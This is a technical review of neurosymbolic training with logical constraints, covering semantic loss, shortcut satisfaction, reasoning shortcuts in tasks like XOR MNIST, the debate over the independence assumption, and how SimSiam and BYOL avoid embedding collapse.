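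With both terms, the outputs had a correlation of 95.4% with the true positions, compared with 80.5% for a network trained on labels. This is weak evidence that training with constraints can work better than training on labels. The network trained on labels reached 99.8% on its training images, and Stewart and Ermon attribute its poor test result to overfitting on so few walks. The test was also lenient because they converted outputs to pixels with a separate scale and offset for each walk. The true position changes steadily with time, so any output that changed steadily during a walk would have scored well.

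### Peach implies Mario

The third task used a logical rule. The images showed up to four video-game characters. Mario always appeared if Peach did, while Yoshi and Bowser appeared at random. One network had to report whether Peach was present (y₁) and another whether Mario was (y₂). The rule y₁ ⇒ y₂, or "Peach implies Mario", forbids only Peach without Mario, one of the four possible combinations. The networks therefore satisfy it if they report both characters, neither character, or only Mario on every image.

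Stewart and Ermon added three terms. One penalizes a network if its answer changes when the image is randomly reflected, which encourages the network to detect a character anywhere in the image. This term is itself a consistency loss, and a constant answer satisfies it perfectly. Another, a spread term, rewards variation in each network's probability across a batch of 16 images.

The remaining term concerns how often the networks give each permitted combination: neither character, Mario only, or both. Let μ be the share of the batch on which a particular combination is the most probable one, and P the probability that the networks give it on one image. The formula penalizes the average of (P − ⅓ + (⅓ − μ))². As printed, the ⅓ terms cancel, leaving (P − μ)², so networks that are certain of the same combination on every image have no penalty. Since the stated purpose is to encourage high entropy,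 one sign is presumably a misprint. With a minus before the inner bracket, the target for P becomes ⅓ + (⅓ − μ), which is above ⅓ for combinations that the networks use too rarely and below it for those they use too often.

On this reading, the effect is easy to calculate for networks that are certain of one permitted combination on each image. The penalties for the three combinations add up to

3(μ₁² + μ₂² + μ₃²) − ⅓

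which is lowest when each share is one third. Equal use costs 0.67, while a constant answer costs 2.67. But suppose that 80% of the images really show neither character, 10% show Mario only and 10% show both. Correct answers would then cost 1.65, so the networks could lower this penalty by reporting characters that are not there. The term is a balance term, and its target is a claim about how often each combination occurs in the data.

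The penalty also needs the spread term, which rewards probabilities that differ between images. If the networks gave all three combinations a probability close to one third on every image, and each came out slightly ahead on a third of the images, the penalty would be almost zero. Without the spread term, training would therefore favor these near-uniform predictions over correct ones.

All these terms together still permit a wrong solution that varies with the image. The Mario network could output yes when both characters are present or when neither is, which exchanges the meanings of "neither" and "Mario only". Later work calls such solutions reasoning shortcuts. Stewart and Ermon excluded this one by designing each network to base its output on one small region of the image. If the Peach network output yes, the Mario network could not use a region close to the one the Peach network had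 used.

On 128 test images, the networks learned to describe each image correctly, but learning failed if any of the three terms was missing. The test was small and used artificial images, and the added terms and the design supplied most of the information that labels would normally provide. Stewart and Ermon describe choosing such terms as a form of supervision. Choosing them can take considerable time, but the work does not grow with the number of images, as labelling does.

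### Semantic loss and the two ways to satisfy an implication

In the formula for the third task, a pair of answers either satisfies the implication or violates it. Gradient descent needs a score that changes smoothly with the probabilities. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, proposed the semantic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy a given logical constraint. For a constraint α and outputs p₁, p₂ and so on, each the probability that one statement is true, it is

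L(α, p) = −ln Σ [product of pᵢ over the true statements × product of (1 − pᵢ) over the false ones]

where the sum runs over all combinations of true and false that α permits. Multiplying the probabilities treats the statements as independent, an assumption with consequences of its own.

Xu and colleagues derived this formula from a list of requirements and proved that only the formula and its multiples meet them all. For example, making the constraint stricter must not lower the loss, and a constraint that fixes a single statement must give the ordinary loss for a labelled answer. It follows that logically equivalent constraints have the same loss, and that any output that is certain and permitted has zero loss, even if the network returns it for every input.

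For "Peach implies Mario", the probability of satisfying the rule is 1 − p₁(1 − p₂), because the only forbidden combination has probability p₁(1 − p₂). The semantic loss is therefore

L = −ln(1 − p₁(1 − p₂))

The derivative of the loss is (1 − p₂) / (1 − p₁(1 − p₂)) with respect to p₁ and −p₁ / (1 − p₁(1 − p₂)) with respect to p₂. Gradient descent therefore lowers p₁, the probability of the premise, and raises p₂, the probability of the conclusion.

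| p₁ (Peach) | p₂ (Mario) | Loss | Slope in p₁ | Slope in p₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.288 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.174 | 0.95 | −0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.174 | 0.24 | −0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

When p₁ and p₂ are both 50%, the loss pushes equally hard in both directions. The image affects the push only through p₁ and p₂, so if the network is equally unsure about a picture of Peach and a picture of an empty field, the push is the same for both.

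The balance is also unstable. Suppose training could adjust the two scores z₁ and z₂ directly, before the sigmoid turns them into probabilities. The loss would then push the premise's score down and the conclusion's score up in the ratio (1 − p₁) : p₂. If p₁ + p₂ is below 1, the premise gets the stronger push, which lowers z₁ + z₂ and makes the imbalance larger at the next step. If the sum is above 1, the conclusion gets the stronger push, and the imbalance also grows. Starting from exactly 50% for both, the network would end up reporting Mario without Peach on every image. In a real network, the scores for different images depend on shared weights and cannot move independently, but the loss still does not reward treating the images differently.

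### Shortcut satisfaction

An implication is true whenever its premise is false. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that networks satisfy implications this way even when they also train on labels. The paper uses "shortcut satisfaction" to mean that a network settles on one easy way of satisfying a constraint, although different inputs call for different ways.

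Their main test uses the MNIST handwritten digits with the labels of all sixes removed. The network instead gets a rule that if an image looks like a 9 after a rotation by 180 degrees, the original is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule by learning to recognize sixes, or by never classifying the rotated images as 9. The slopes above suggest that the second is more likely, because the remaining labels contain no sixes and so train the network never to answer 6. If it gives a rotated six a 90% chance of being a 9, and the original a 1% chance of being a 6, the push against the premise is (1 − 0.9)/0.01 = 10 times as strong as the push towards the conclusion. The conclusion would get the stronger push only if the network gave the rotated image more than a 99% chance of being a 9.

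The results fit this account. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, repeated the test with 10,000 training samples. The table gives percentages from both papers, and its last two columns cover only sixes.

| Test | Method | Overall accuracy | Rotated six not called 9 | Six called 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Labels only | 89.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 |
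| Li and colleagues | Semantic loss | 85.5 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Dual variables | 98.8 | 49.7 | 97.7 |
| Takemura and Inoue | Labels only | 88.4 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| Takemura and Inoue | Semantic loss | 76.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Takemura and Inoue | Dual variables | 83.5 | 96.9 | 0.0 |
| Takemura and Inoue | Matrix method | 96.7 | 77.7 | 92.3 |

When the rule is added through semantic loss, it holds for nearly all sixes, but the network recognizes none of them. Its overall accuracy is also lower than that of the network trained without the rule. Li and colleagues tried four other ways of adding the rule, and the resulting networks also recognized no sixes.

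The dual variables in the table are the remedy of Li and colleagues. They rewrite the rule as an either-or statement: the rotated image is not a 9, or the original is a 6. Each alternative has a cost, S₁ or S₂, which measures how far the network is from satisfying it. The cost of the whole rule is

τ₁S₁ + τ₂S₂, with τ₁ + τ₂ = 1 and neither weight negative

Training lowers this loss by adjusting the network and the weights τ₁ and τ₂ together. While both weights are well above zero, both alternatives contribute to the gradient, which also pushes the network towards answering 6. (For an "and" instead of an "or", training adjusts the weights to raise the loss, which emphasizes the part that the network violates most.) The method also automatically sets how much the rule counts relative to the labels. It divides the squared loss by a variance that tracks the average violation, so the rule counts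 for more as violations become rarer.

However, the remedy does not remove the shortcut from the minima. Once the weights reach their best values, the loss for an either-or rule equals the smaller of S₁ and S₂, which is zero if the network never predicts 9 for a rotated image. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is zero exactly when the network satisfies the rule, regardless of how it does so. Their method instead changes the path of training, so its success depends on the details of a run.

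This may be why the method recognized 97.7% of the sixes in the original experiment and none in the rerun by Takemura and Inoue. The rerun used only five passes over the data, so the difference could also come from the settings. Both papers report averages over five or ten runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The remedy looks promising but fragile until someone reconciles the two results.

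Takemura and Inoue encode the rules as a matrix in which each entry stands for a definite statement about a digit. They attribute their better result to this encoding, which they say forces near-certain outputs, so the network has to classify the digit to satisfy the rule. But a near-certain "not a 9" would also satisfy the rule, and NeurASP, which also ties outputs to definite statements, recognized no sixes. They concede that tying outputs to definite statements is not enough by itself. When they hid the nines instead and reversed the rule, their method recognized only 65.6% of the nines. DeepStochLog, an older method that builds rules into a probabilistic grammar, recognized 97.7% of the sixes and 96.2% of the nines.

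Li and colleagues also tested rules on the length of the shortest path between two points in a network of roads. The distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, and a detour through C cannot be shorter. Any positive constant satisfies both rules. The neural network also had correct distances to learn from, which rule out a constant, but fitting those distances could still conflict with satisfying the rules. An earlier method, DL2, raised the share of satisfied constraints from 43.9% to 65.3% but increased the mean squared error from 8.90 to 14.21. Using dual variables raised the share to 69.0% and reduced the error to 7.09.

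### Semantic loss beside labels

Xu and colleagues use the semantic loss to supplement labels, adding it to the existing loss with an adjustable weight. Their simplest application is classification with few labels, where the constraint is that exactly one class applies to each image. If a network with ten separate outputs gives each class 10%, the probability that exactly one applies is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.39, and the loss is 0.95. If it gives one class 100% and the others 0%, the loss is zero, whether or not that class is right. The semantic loss therefore encourages confident predictions on unlabelled images, but it does not penalize a network that predicts "3" with certainty for every image.

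The labels rule out that second solution. Xu and colleagues chose the labelled images so that all classes were equally common, and a constant "3" would be wrong on nine tenths of them. Test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Data set | Labelled images | Labels only | With semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 78.46 | 98.38 |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 94.26 | 98.78 |
| MNIST | All | 99.34 | 99.36 |
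| FASHION (clothing) | 100 | 69.45 | 86.74 |
| FASHION | All | 89.87 | 89.81 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 4,000 | 77.13 | 81.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | All | 90.96 | 90.92 |

The gains are large when labels are scarce and disappear when every image is labelled. A network trained on fully labelled data already satisfies the constraint on almost all its training images, so the added loss is close to zero. Most of the gain on MNIST probably comes simply from making predictions more confident, since an ordinary entropy penalty reached 96.27% with 100 labels. Xu and colleagues warn that the method depends on a good underlying classifier. The semantic loss makes the network more confident in its predictions on unlabelled images, which helps if most of them are already right. In the missing-six test, the network's predictions for sixes were all wrong, and the added loss did not correct them.

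Semantic loss can also help a network trained on fully labelled data if the outputs have a complicated structure. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a network to find shortest paths on a four-by-four grid with some connections removed. The share of outputs that formed a valid path between the right endpoints rose from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share of entirely correct paths rose from 5.6% to 28.5%. A constant output cannot satisfy this constraint on every example, because the endpoints change. In another experiment, the network predicted how people rank four kinds of sushi. Any fixed ranking is valid for everybody, so only the labels train the network to distinguish between people. Valid rankings rose from 2.7% to 55.3% and correct ones from 1.0% to 13.6%. In both experiments, the accuracy of the individual yes-no outputs fell by about three percentage points, and most of the valid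 outputs were still incorrect, because many different outputs can satisfy the constraint.

Rules and labels still play the same roles in current work. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language models to translate descriptions of rules into logical formulas, then trained networks with those formulas and labels. They describe semantic loss as a soft penalty on a standard classifier. It influences training, but at test time the classifier gives its most probable answer, which may break the rule. The alternative they examine most closely, a semantic probabilistic layer, gives every forbidden combination a probability of zero and rescales the rest, so the probability of satisfying the rule is always one. The rule alone therefore provides no training signal, and everything the network learns about the permitted answers comes from the labels.

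With this layer, a network can learn from labels to avoid wrong answers that a loose rule permits, but no label can restore a correct answer that the layer forbids. In their tests on CIFAR-10, two formulas that permitted about 19 times as many combinations as the correct one lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, by 0.06 to 0.07. Machine-written formulas equivalent to the correct one lowered it about as much, so the extra freedom seems to have done no harm. On a task about patterns of shapes, a formula that kept only 2% of the valid combinations lowered the score by 0.36. Bortolotti and colleagues note that with semantic loss, a faulty formula only biases the training, so the network can still learn from labels to favour an answer that the formula excludes.

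## How a network chooses among several permitted answers

A logical constraint often allows several answers, and the semantic loss does not favour the right one. Which answer the network learns depends on the form of its outputs, its starting weights and any other information in the data. Some networks assign nearly all the probability to one answer without any evidence for it, while others use every symbol consistently but with the wrong meaning.

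### Two lights that may not both be on

Neurosymbolic learning combines neural networks with logical rules. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a traffic light. A network predicts whether the red light is on and whether the green light is on, and a rule forbids both at once. The three permitted answers are red only, green only and neither.

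As with Peach and Mario, most such systems output one probability per symbol, here p(r) and p(g), and treat the symbols as independent once the image is given. The semantic loss is then

L = −ln(1 − p(r)p(g))

At p(r) = p(g) = 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.75 = 0.288. It reaches zero only if p(r)p(g) = 0, which requires the network to assign probability 0 to at least one light being on.

Suppose glare hides which of the two lights is on. The right answer is 50% for red only and 50% for green only, but independent outputs cannot represent it. If the network gives each light a 50% probability of being on, it also gives a 25% chance to both being on and 25% to neither. Training on the semantic loss then moves the network away from these probabilities and towards ruling out one of the lights.

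The starting values determine which light the network turns off. "Not both" is also an implication (red implies not green), so any imbalance between the two lights grows, as it did with Peach and Mario. The light that starts out less probable gets the stronger push towards off.

The alternative is a joint output, with one probability for each of the four combinations. The loss is then −ln(1 − p(both)), which is zero whenever the forbidden combination has zero probability, no matter how the rest is divided among the other three. Van Krieken and colleagues trained both kinds of output for 10,000 steps, starting from a 70% chance that both lights were on. The independent outputs always ended with one light certainly off. The joint outputs ended in many different mixtures, though they also tended towards certainty about one combination. A joint output therefore allows a network to spread probability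 over all the permitted combinations, but doing so does not lower the semantic loss.

One could instead keep the outputs independent and discard the forbidden combination afterwards. Two probabilities of 50% would then give each permitted combination a probability of one third, a reasonable answer. But training on the semantic loss does not stop at 50%, because the loss there is still 0.288.

### Implicants and separate minima

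Van Krieken and colleagues prove a general theorem that covers the traffic light. Independent outputs have zero semantic loss exactly when the values they give with certainty form an implicant. An implicant is a partial list of values that guarantees the constraint is satisfied, whatever the remaining values are. "Red is off" and "green is off" are each implicants of the traffic-light rule.

If an output is uncertain, both of its values have nonzero probability. Because the outputs are independent, every combination of the uncertain values also has nonzero probability. The loss is zero only if all these combinations are permitted, which means that the certain values alone guarantee that the constraint is satisfied. A stricter constraint therefore requires the network to fix more values.

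The implicants also show whether training can move from one perfect solution to another. In the traffic light example, the network can start from "red only", lower p(r) to zero while green stays off, and then raise p(g), with zero loss throughout.

If exactly one light must be on, the only implicants are the two complete answers, red only and green only. Any path between them passes through a point where p(r) = p(g) = p. At that point the probability of satisfying the rule is 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half, so the loss rises to at least 0.693. A network that output a joint distribution over the two lights could move probability from one answer to the other without raising the loss.

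The loss usually has several separate minima. In a standard test called MNIST Addition, a network sees two handwritten digits and is trained only on their sum. Six ordered pairs sum to 5, from 0 and 5 to 5 and 0, and each is a separate minimum because fixing one digit determines the other. When outputs are independent, the loss is convex (roughly bowl-shaped, with no separate low points) only if the constraint fixes certain outputs and leaves the others entirely free, which amounts to labelling the fixed outputs.

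These results concern the outputs for one input, not the loss landscape over the network's weights. Because many inputs share those weights, other examples may determine the answer that a single example leaves open.

### The objection about negative examples

The cause of this false certainty is disputed. In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) argue that it comes from an incomplete loss. In their account, the standard semantic loss also covers negative examples, inputs known to break the rule. For such an input the loss is −ln(p(r)p(g)), which is zero only if the network is certain that both lights are on.

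One experiment used pairs of MNIST images in which a 1 means that a light is on and a 0 that it is off. One network read the red light's image and another read the green light's. The training labels showed only whether each pair obeyed the rule. When training included negative examples, which break the rule, the networks learned to recognize the digits almost perfectly. Without them, the networks collapsed completely and reported both lights off for every pair, even when both were on. This solution satisfies the rule on every positive example.

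Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires also tested a single network with a joint output. It took both images as input and assigned probabilities to the four combinations using the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities that sum to one. The network recognized the forbidden pairs but gave nearly the same answer for all the permitted ones. They explain this with a winner-take-all theorem from Zombori and colleagues, under which each training step increases the probability of the likelier of two acceptable answers relative to the other.

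The slope of the loss shows why. If S is the total probability of the acceptable answers, training pushes up the score of an acceptable answer with probability p by an amount proportional to

p(1 − S)/S

If a network assigns probabilities of 30%, 25% and 25% to three acceptable answers and 20% to the forbidden one, the pushes toward the acceptable answers are 0.075, 0.0625 and 0.0625. The most likely answer therefore increases its lead only because it started ahead. The proof covers only a single linear layer followed by a softmax, but experiments show the effect in deep networks too.

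The objection that van Krieken and colleagues used a non-standard loss is doubtful, because the formula that Xu and colleagues derived in 2018 contains no term for negative examples. But the objection succeeds on a practical point, because Xu and colleagues used the formula alongside labels, and a proof about the semantic loss alone does not show what happens when other training signals are present.

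It is less clear that independence caused the good result. The rule forbids only one combination, so if a pair is marked as forbidden, both images must show a 1, and each negative example in effect labels two digits. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) makes this point in reply, and uses a task in which no example identifies a digit.

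### Swapped digits that satisfy every constraint

In this task, called XOR MNIST, each image shows a 0 or a 1, and training reveals only whether the two digits in a pair differ. One network reads both images. Suppose that it reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

| Digits shown | Do they differ? | Swapped reading | Does the reading differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | No | 1, 1 | No |
| 0, 1 | Yes | 1, 0 | Yes |
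| 1, 0 | Yes | 0, 1 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | No | 0, 0 | No |

A network that swaps the two digits gets every training answer right even though it misreads every digit. This is a reasoning shortcut, a mapping that varies with the input and satisfies every constraint but gives the symbols the wrong meaning. Van Krieken and colleagues trained a network with independent outputs 20 times. All 20 runs learned to tell whether the digits differ, but 11 had swapped the digits.

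Penalties on constant outputs cannot prevent the swap, because the swapped outputs are not constant. Swapping replaces each probability p with 1 − p, which leaves the entropy on each example and the variance across a batch unchanged, so confidence and spread terms have the same value for both readings. So does a balance term with a target of half zeros and half ones. If 70% of the images showed a 0 and the target reflected this, the balance term would penalize the swap, but only because someone had supplied that proportion. The argument resembles the theorem of Farquhar and colleagues on arbitrary yes-no features, except that here the training answers are correct and plentiful.

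A reasoning shortcut does harm when someone uses the symbols for another purpose. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. If its network reports pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops whenever it should. But if the same network is then used in an emergency vehicle, which may proceed as long as no pedestrian is on the road, the vehicle could drive at people.

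More data of the same kind does not help. Three yes-no symbols for green lights, red lights and pedestrians have eight combinations, of which one means "go" and seven mean "stop". Marconato and colleagues present a theorem by Yang and colleagues for such cases. If a training answer is compatible with several combinations, some network predicts the answers perfectly while its error on the symbols is arbitrarily large. The theorem assumes no limits on what the network can compute. It does not show that training would find such a network, but the 11 swapped runs show that training can find one.

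### What independent outputs cannot represent

If the data don't determine which reading is right, a network should ideally split its probability between them. For two different digits, it would give 50% to (0, 1) and 50% to (1, 0). A network with independent outputs can't represent this split. It would have to give each digit a 50% chance of being a 1, which puts 25% on each of the four pairs and leaves only a 50% probability that the digits differ. Such a network can be certain that the digits differ only if it commits to one reading.

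Van Krieken and colleagues generalize this. For each input, the competing readings produce a set of combinations of symbol values. Independent outputs can keep all the readings open only if every such set consists of all the completions of one implicant, meaning that some symbols have the same value throughout the set and the others take every possible combination of values. This happens if, for example, training reveals the first symbol and nothing about the second. Few practical tasks meet this condition. Representing every possible weighting of the readings requires a stricter condition, that each set contain at most two combinations, which differ in a single symbol. Both results hold for any function from inputs to independent probabilities, so a larger network would not help.

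A joint output can represent the uncertainty, but the semantic loss still drives it towards one answer. Van Krieken and colleagues therefore also tried a uniform loss, which penalizes a network for departing from equal probabilities over all combinations compatible with the training answer. They compared three kinds of output, including an autoregressive one that predicts the first digit, then the second given the first, and can represent any joint distribution. In the table, "digits" is the percentage of digits that the network identified correctly, and "gap" is the calibration error, which is the average difference, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy.

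| Output | Loss | Traffic light: digits | Traffic light: gap | XOR: digits | XOR: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Semantic | 99.9 | 0.2 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Independent | Uniform | 46.3 | 30.2 | 46.3 | 28.7 |
| Joint | Semantic | 69.3 | 29.7 | 53.6 | 45.0 |
| Joint | Uniform | 75.7 | 0.8 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| Autoregressive | Semantic | 99.9 | 0.1 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Autoregressive | Uniform | 88.8 | 15.0 | 51.0 | 10.2 |

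On XOR, the best expected accuracy is about 50% on average, so only the gap shows whether the network's outputs reflect its uncertainty. The uniform loss reduces the gap from 45.0 to 6.6 for joint outputs, but it causes a collapse for independent outputs. Whichever of the two possible answers a training pair has, the best independent output is 50% for each digit, so every pair gets the same output. These networks answered the training question correctly only 51.5% of the time.

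The joint network of Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires did badly on the traffic-light task, but the table shows the autoregressive network reaching 99.9% on it with the semantic loss, although that network does not assume independence either. The winner-take-all effect therefore seems to come from a softmax that treats the combinations as unrelated options, not from dropping the independence assumption itself. The table is also evidence against recommending joint outputs in general, because no row is best on both tasks and choosing the right loss requires knowing in advance whether the task has a reasoning shortcut.

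Both sides now accept that independent outputs can learn the traffic-light task from positive and negative examples, and that joint outputs can also drift towards one answer. They disagree about which tasks are typical. Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires conclude that independence is not one of the field's difficulties. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the traffic-light task cannot support that conclusion because it has no reasoning shortcut.

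They also disagree about what counts as an independent model. Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires note that DeepProbLog, a programming language for such systems, can represent any distribution using only independent random choices. Van Krieken and colleagues agree, but point out that this requires adding choices to the program, such as a hidden coin toss that determines which reading applies. Standard benchmarks supply a fixed program without such additions. Both sides are right on this point because they are describing different models.

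### Keeping several readings open

A full joint output over n yes-no symbols needs 2ⁿ probabilities, which is more than a million for 20 symbols. A smaller alternative is to average several sets of independent outputs. Two sets are enough for XOR, since one can represent (0, 1) and the other (1, 0). Van Krieken and colleagues prove that two sets always connect the separate minima. But giving every permitted combination some probability can take far more sets. For addition, the number required grows exponentially with the number of digits.

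An entropy term can help a joint output keep its probability spread over several permitted combinations. It rewards an even spread, whereas a confidence term does the opposite. Van Krieken and colleagues gave the entropy term a weight α and the semantic loss a weight 1 − α. In the traffic light example with α = 0.1, the joint output always ended with a probability close to one third for each permitted combination. With α = 0.01, training nearly preserved the starting balance among the permitted combinations and removed only the forbidden one. They warn that finding such a value would be extremely hard in practice.

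With independent outputs, the same term did not help. At α = 0.1, every run ended with a probability of 0.023 for the forbidden combination. Each light has about a 15% chance of being on, so the network gives 72% to neither light and only 13% to each light alone. The term is meant to favour equal probabilities, which independent outputs cannot reach without breaking the rule. The published formula for the term appears to lack its logarithms, but adding them reproduces the 0.023.

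All these methods assume that the permitted combinations should get similar weight unless something else distinguishes them. That may be reasonable for two digits, but it is less reasonable for a traffic light, because the permitted combination with every lamp off almost never occurs.

### Finding the right reading

Other remedies add information until only one reading remains. Sometimes changing the training question is enough. If the training answer were the sum of two binary digits instead of whether they differ, a pair of zeros would give 0 and a pair of ones would give 2, so a network that swapped the digits would get these sums wrong. Marconato and colleagues describe a general condition from Wang and colleagues, which requires that the same network read every image and that each pair of identical digits have its own training answer. Under this condition, the error on the digits falls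 to zero as the error on the answers does, though more slowly. For two digits, it is bounded by a multiple of the square root of the error on the answers.

The guarantee can fail if the training data contain only a few of the possible pairs. The MNIST-Half test provides four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two fix the readings of 0 and 1. A network that uses only the digits 0 to 4 can still read the images of 2, 3 and 4 in three ways that satisfy every sum: correctly as 2, 3 and 4, or incorrectly as either 3, 2 and 3 or 4, 1 and 2.

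*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the search for such readings as a constraint problem. According to Marconato and colleagues, it shows that a task can be free of shortcuts only if swapping two symbol values never turns one valid reading into another. A task that meets this condition can still have shortcuts. In MNIST-Half, no single swap turns any of the three readings into another, but the task has two shortcuts.

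Adding 0 + 2 = 2 determines the reading of 2, and the other sums then determine 3 and 4. Takemura and Inoue measured how well several methods use such additions, including the matrix-based logic programming that had recovered most of the missing sixes. The percentages are accuracies on single digits from 0 to 4.

| Method | Four sums | Plus 0 + 2 | Plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | Plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | Plus all three |
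|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| NeurASP, arithmetic rule | 41.0 | 41.1 | 91.5 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| NeurASP, listed digit pairs | 41.1 | 97.4 | 91.7 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 99.5 |

Zeros and ones make up about 41% of these test images, so a score of 41% is expected from a network that reads them correctly and gets 2, 3 and 4 wrong, as both shortcuts do. The matrix method then improves steadily as sums are added, but NeurASP with listed pairs needs fewer added sums to reach the same accuracy. A single extra sum rules out every reading except the correct one, so the matrix method's 68.3% at that stage shows that training can miss the right solution even when no other is permitted.

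Takemura and Inoue also interpret the low scores of semantic loss and DeepProbLog as shortcuts, but this is hard to reconcile with the task. Any reading that satisfies the four sums gets 0 and 1 right and so scores at least 41%. A score of 19.1% is about what a network would get by reporting the same digit for every image. Another difficulty with the comparison is that the printed encoding gives each sum with one particular digit pair, such as 2 and 3 for the sum 5. Taken literally, this labels the digits and would exclude the shortcuts from the start. The method's advantage therefore needs confirmation on other tasks, and Takemura and Inoue caution that they tested only handwritten digits.

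The simplest remedy is to label a few symbols directly. In XOR MNIST, one labelled digit distinguishes the correct reading from the swapped one, and in MNIST-Half one labelled 2 does the same. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) builds on this with prototypes, reference points in the embedding space, one for each symbol. It reports significant improvements from very few labels on synthetic tasks and driving scenes. In theory, the method greatly reduces the number of possible shortcuts, but this result assumes that the embeddings form clusters. If images of one symbol are scattered among those of another, labelling one image does little to identify the rest.

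## Identical embeddings for every input, and the asymmetric training that avoids them

Self-supervised image training teaches a network, without labels or logical rules, to give the same embedding to two views of a photograph, such as two random crops with altered colours. Other systems can then use the embeddings, for instance to recognize objects from only a few labelled examples. The network could also satisfy this training by giving every photograph the same embedding. One family of methods avoids this complete collapse by treating the two views differently during training, without adding any term to the loss. Researchers agree on which of these arrangements work but not on why they do.

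### Two copies of one network

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, reduced the approach to a few parts and called the result SimSiam. Two copies of a network with identical weights, the encoder, turn the two views into embeddings z₁ and z₂. A much smaller network, the predictor, then turns z₁ into p₁ and z₂ into p₂. The loss is

L = −½ cos(p₁, z₂) − ½ cos(p₂, z₁)

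where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The lowest possible loss is therefore −1. SimSiam applies stop-gradient to z₂ in the first term and to z₁ in the second, so each term changes the weights only through the branch with the predictor. The other embedding is a fixed target for that step, and the next step computes new targets with the updated weights.

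Chen and He trained SimSiam for 100 passes over ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then froze the encoder and used labels to train a linear classifier on its output, which reached 67.7% accuracy. When they removed stop-gradient and changed nothing else, the loss quickly fell to −1 and the accuracy was 0.1%, no better than guessing.

Chen and He point out that chance-level accuracy does not prove collapse, because a network whose training diverges can also score 0.1%. They therefore measured how much the embeddings varied by scaling each one to length one and computing the standard deviation of each coordinate over many images. This is zero if every image gets the same embedding. The squares of a scaled embedding's d coordinates add up to one, so their average is 1/d. Without collapse, if the coordinates average zero over the images and vary about equally, each has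 a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.022 for SimSiam's 2,048 coordinates. The run with stop-gradient stayed near this value, while the run without it fell to zero.

A standard deviation near 1/√d rules out complete collapse but little else, and the check does not detect dimensional collapse. Suppose half the images get the embedding (1, 1, …, 1)/√d and the other half get its opposite. Every coordinate then has a standard deviation of exactly 1/√d, although the embeddings only separate the images into two groups.

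### The predictor and its position

Stop-gradient does not prevent collapse by itself. When Chen and He kept it but removed the predictor, accuracy was again 0.1%. Without a predictor, both terms of the loss compare z₁ with z₂. One term moves z₁ towards z₂ and the other moves z₂ towards z₁, so together they produce the same gradient as the loss without stop-gradient, but half as large. Using only one of the terms avoids this equivalence, but that version also failed without a predictor.

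The predictor also has to learn. When its weights were fixed at their random starting values, accuracy was 1.5%. Training failed to converge rather than collapsing, since the loss stayed high. Keeping the predictor's learning rate constant gave slightly higher accuracy than decaying it (68.1% against 67.7%). Chen and He suggest that the predictor needs to keep adapting to the latest embeddings.

Batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and variance over the batch, could plausibly have been what prevented collapse, since it makes each output depend on the other images. Removing it from the encoder's final layers and from the predictor lowered accuracy to 34.6% but did not cause collapse. The version without stop-gradient collapsed even with all its batch normalization in place.

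*How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (Zhang et al., 2022) examined where the predictor has to be, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, on which random guessing gives 1% accuracy.

| Arrangement | What training adjusts the encoder to do | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | Make the predictor's output match the other view's embedding | 66.62 |
| No predictor or stop-gradient | Make the two embeddings match | 1 |
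| Predictor on both sides | Make the two predictor outputs match | 1 |
| Mirror image of SimSiam | Make the embedding match the predictor's output for the other view | 1 |

The last arrangement has the same parts as SimSiam, including stop-gradient, but it blocks the gradient on the predictor's side instead of the target's. Treating the views differently therefore doesn't prevent collapse unless the encoder learns through the predictor and the target has not passed through the predictor.

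### A slowly averaged teacher

SimSiam simplifies an earlier method, BYOL, in which a second network, the teacher, produces the targets. After each training step, BYOL sets the teacher's weights to a weighted average of their old values and the encoder's current weights, typically with a weight of 0.996 on the old values. The teacher therefore follows the encoder with a delay, and gradient descent never updates it.

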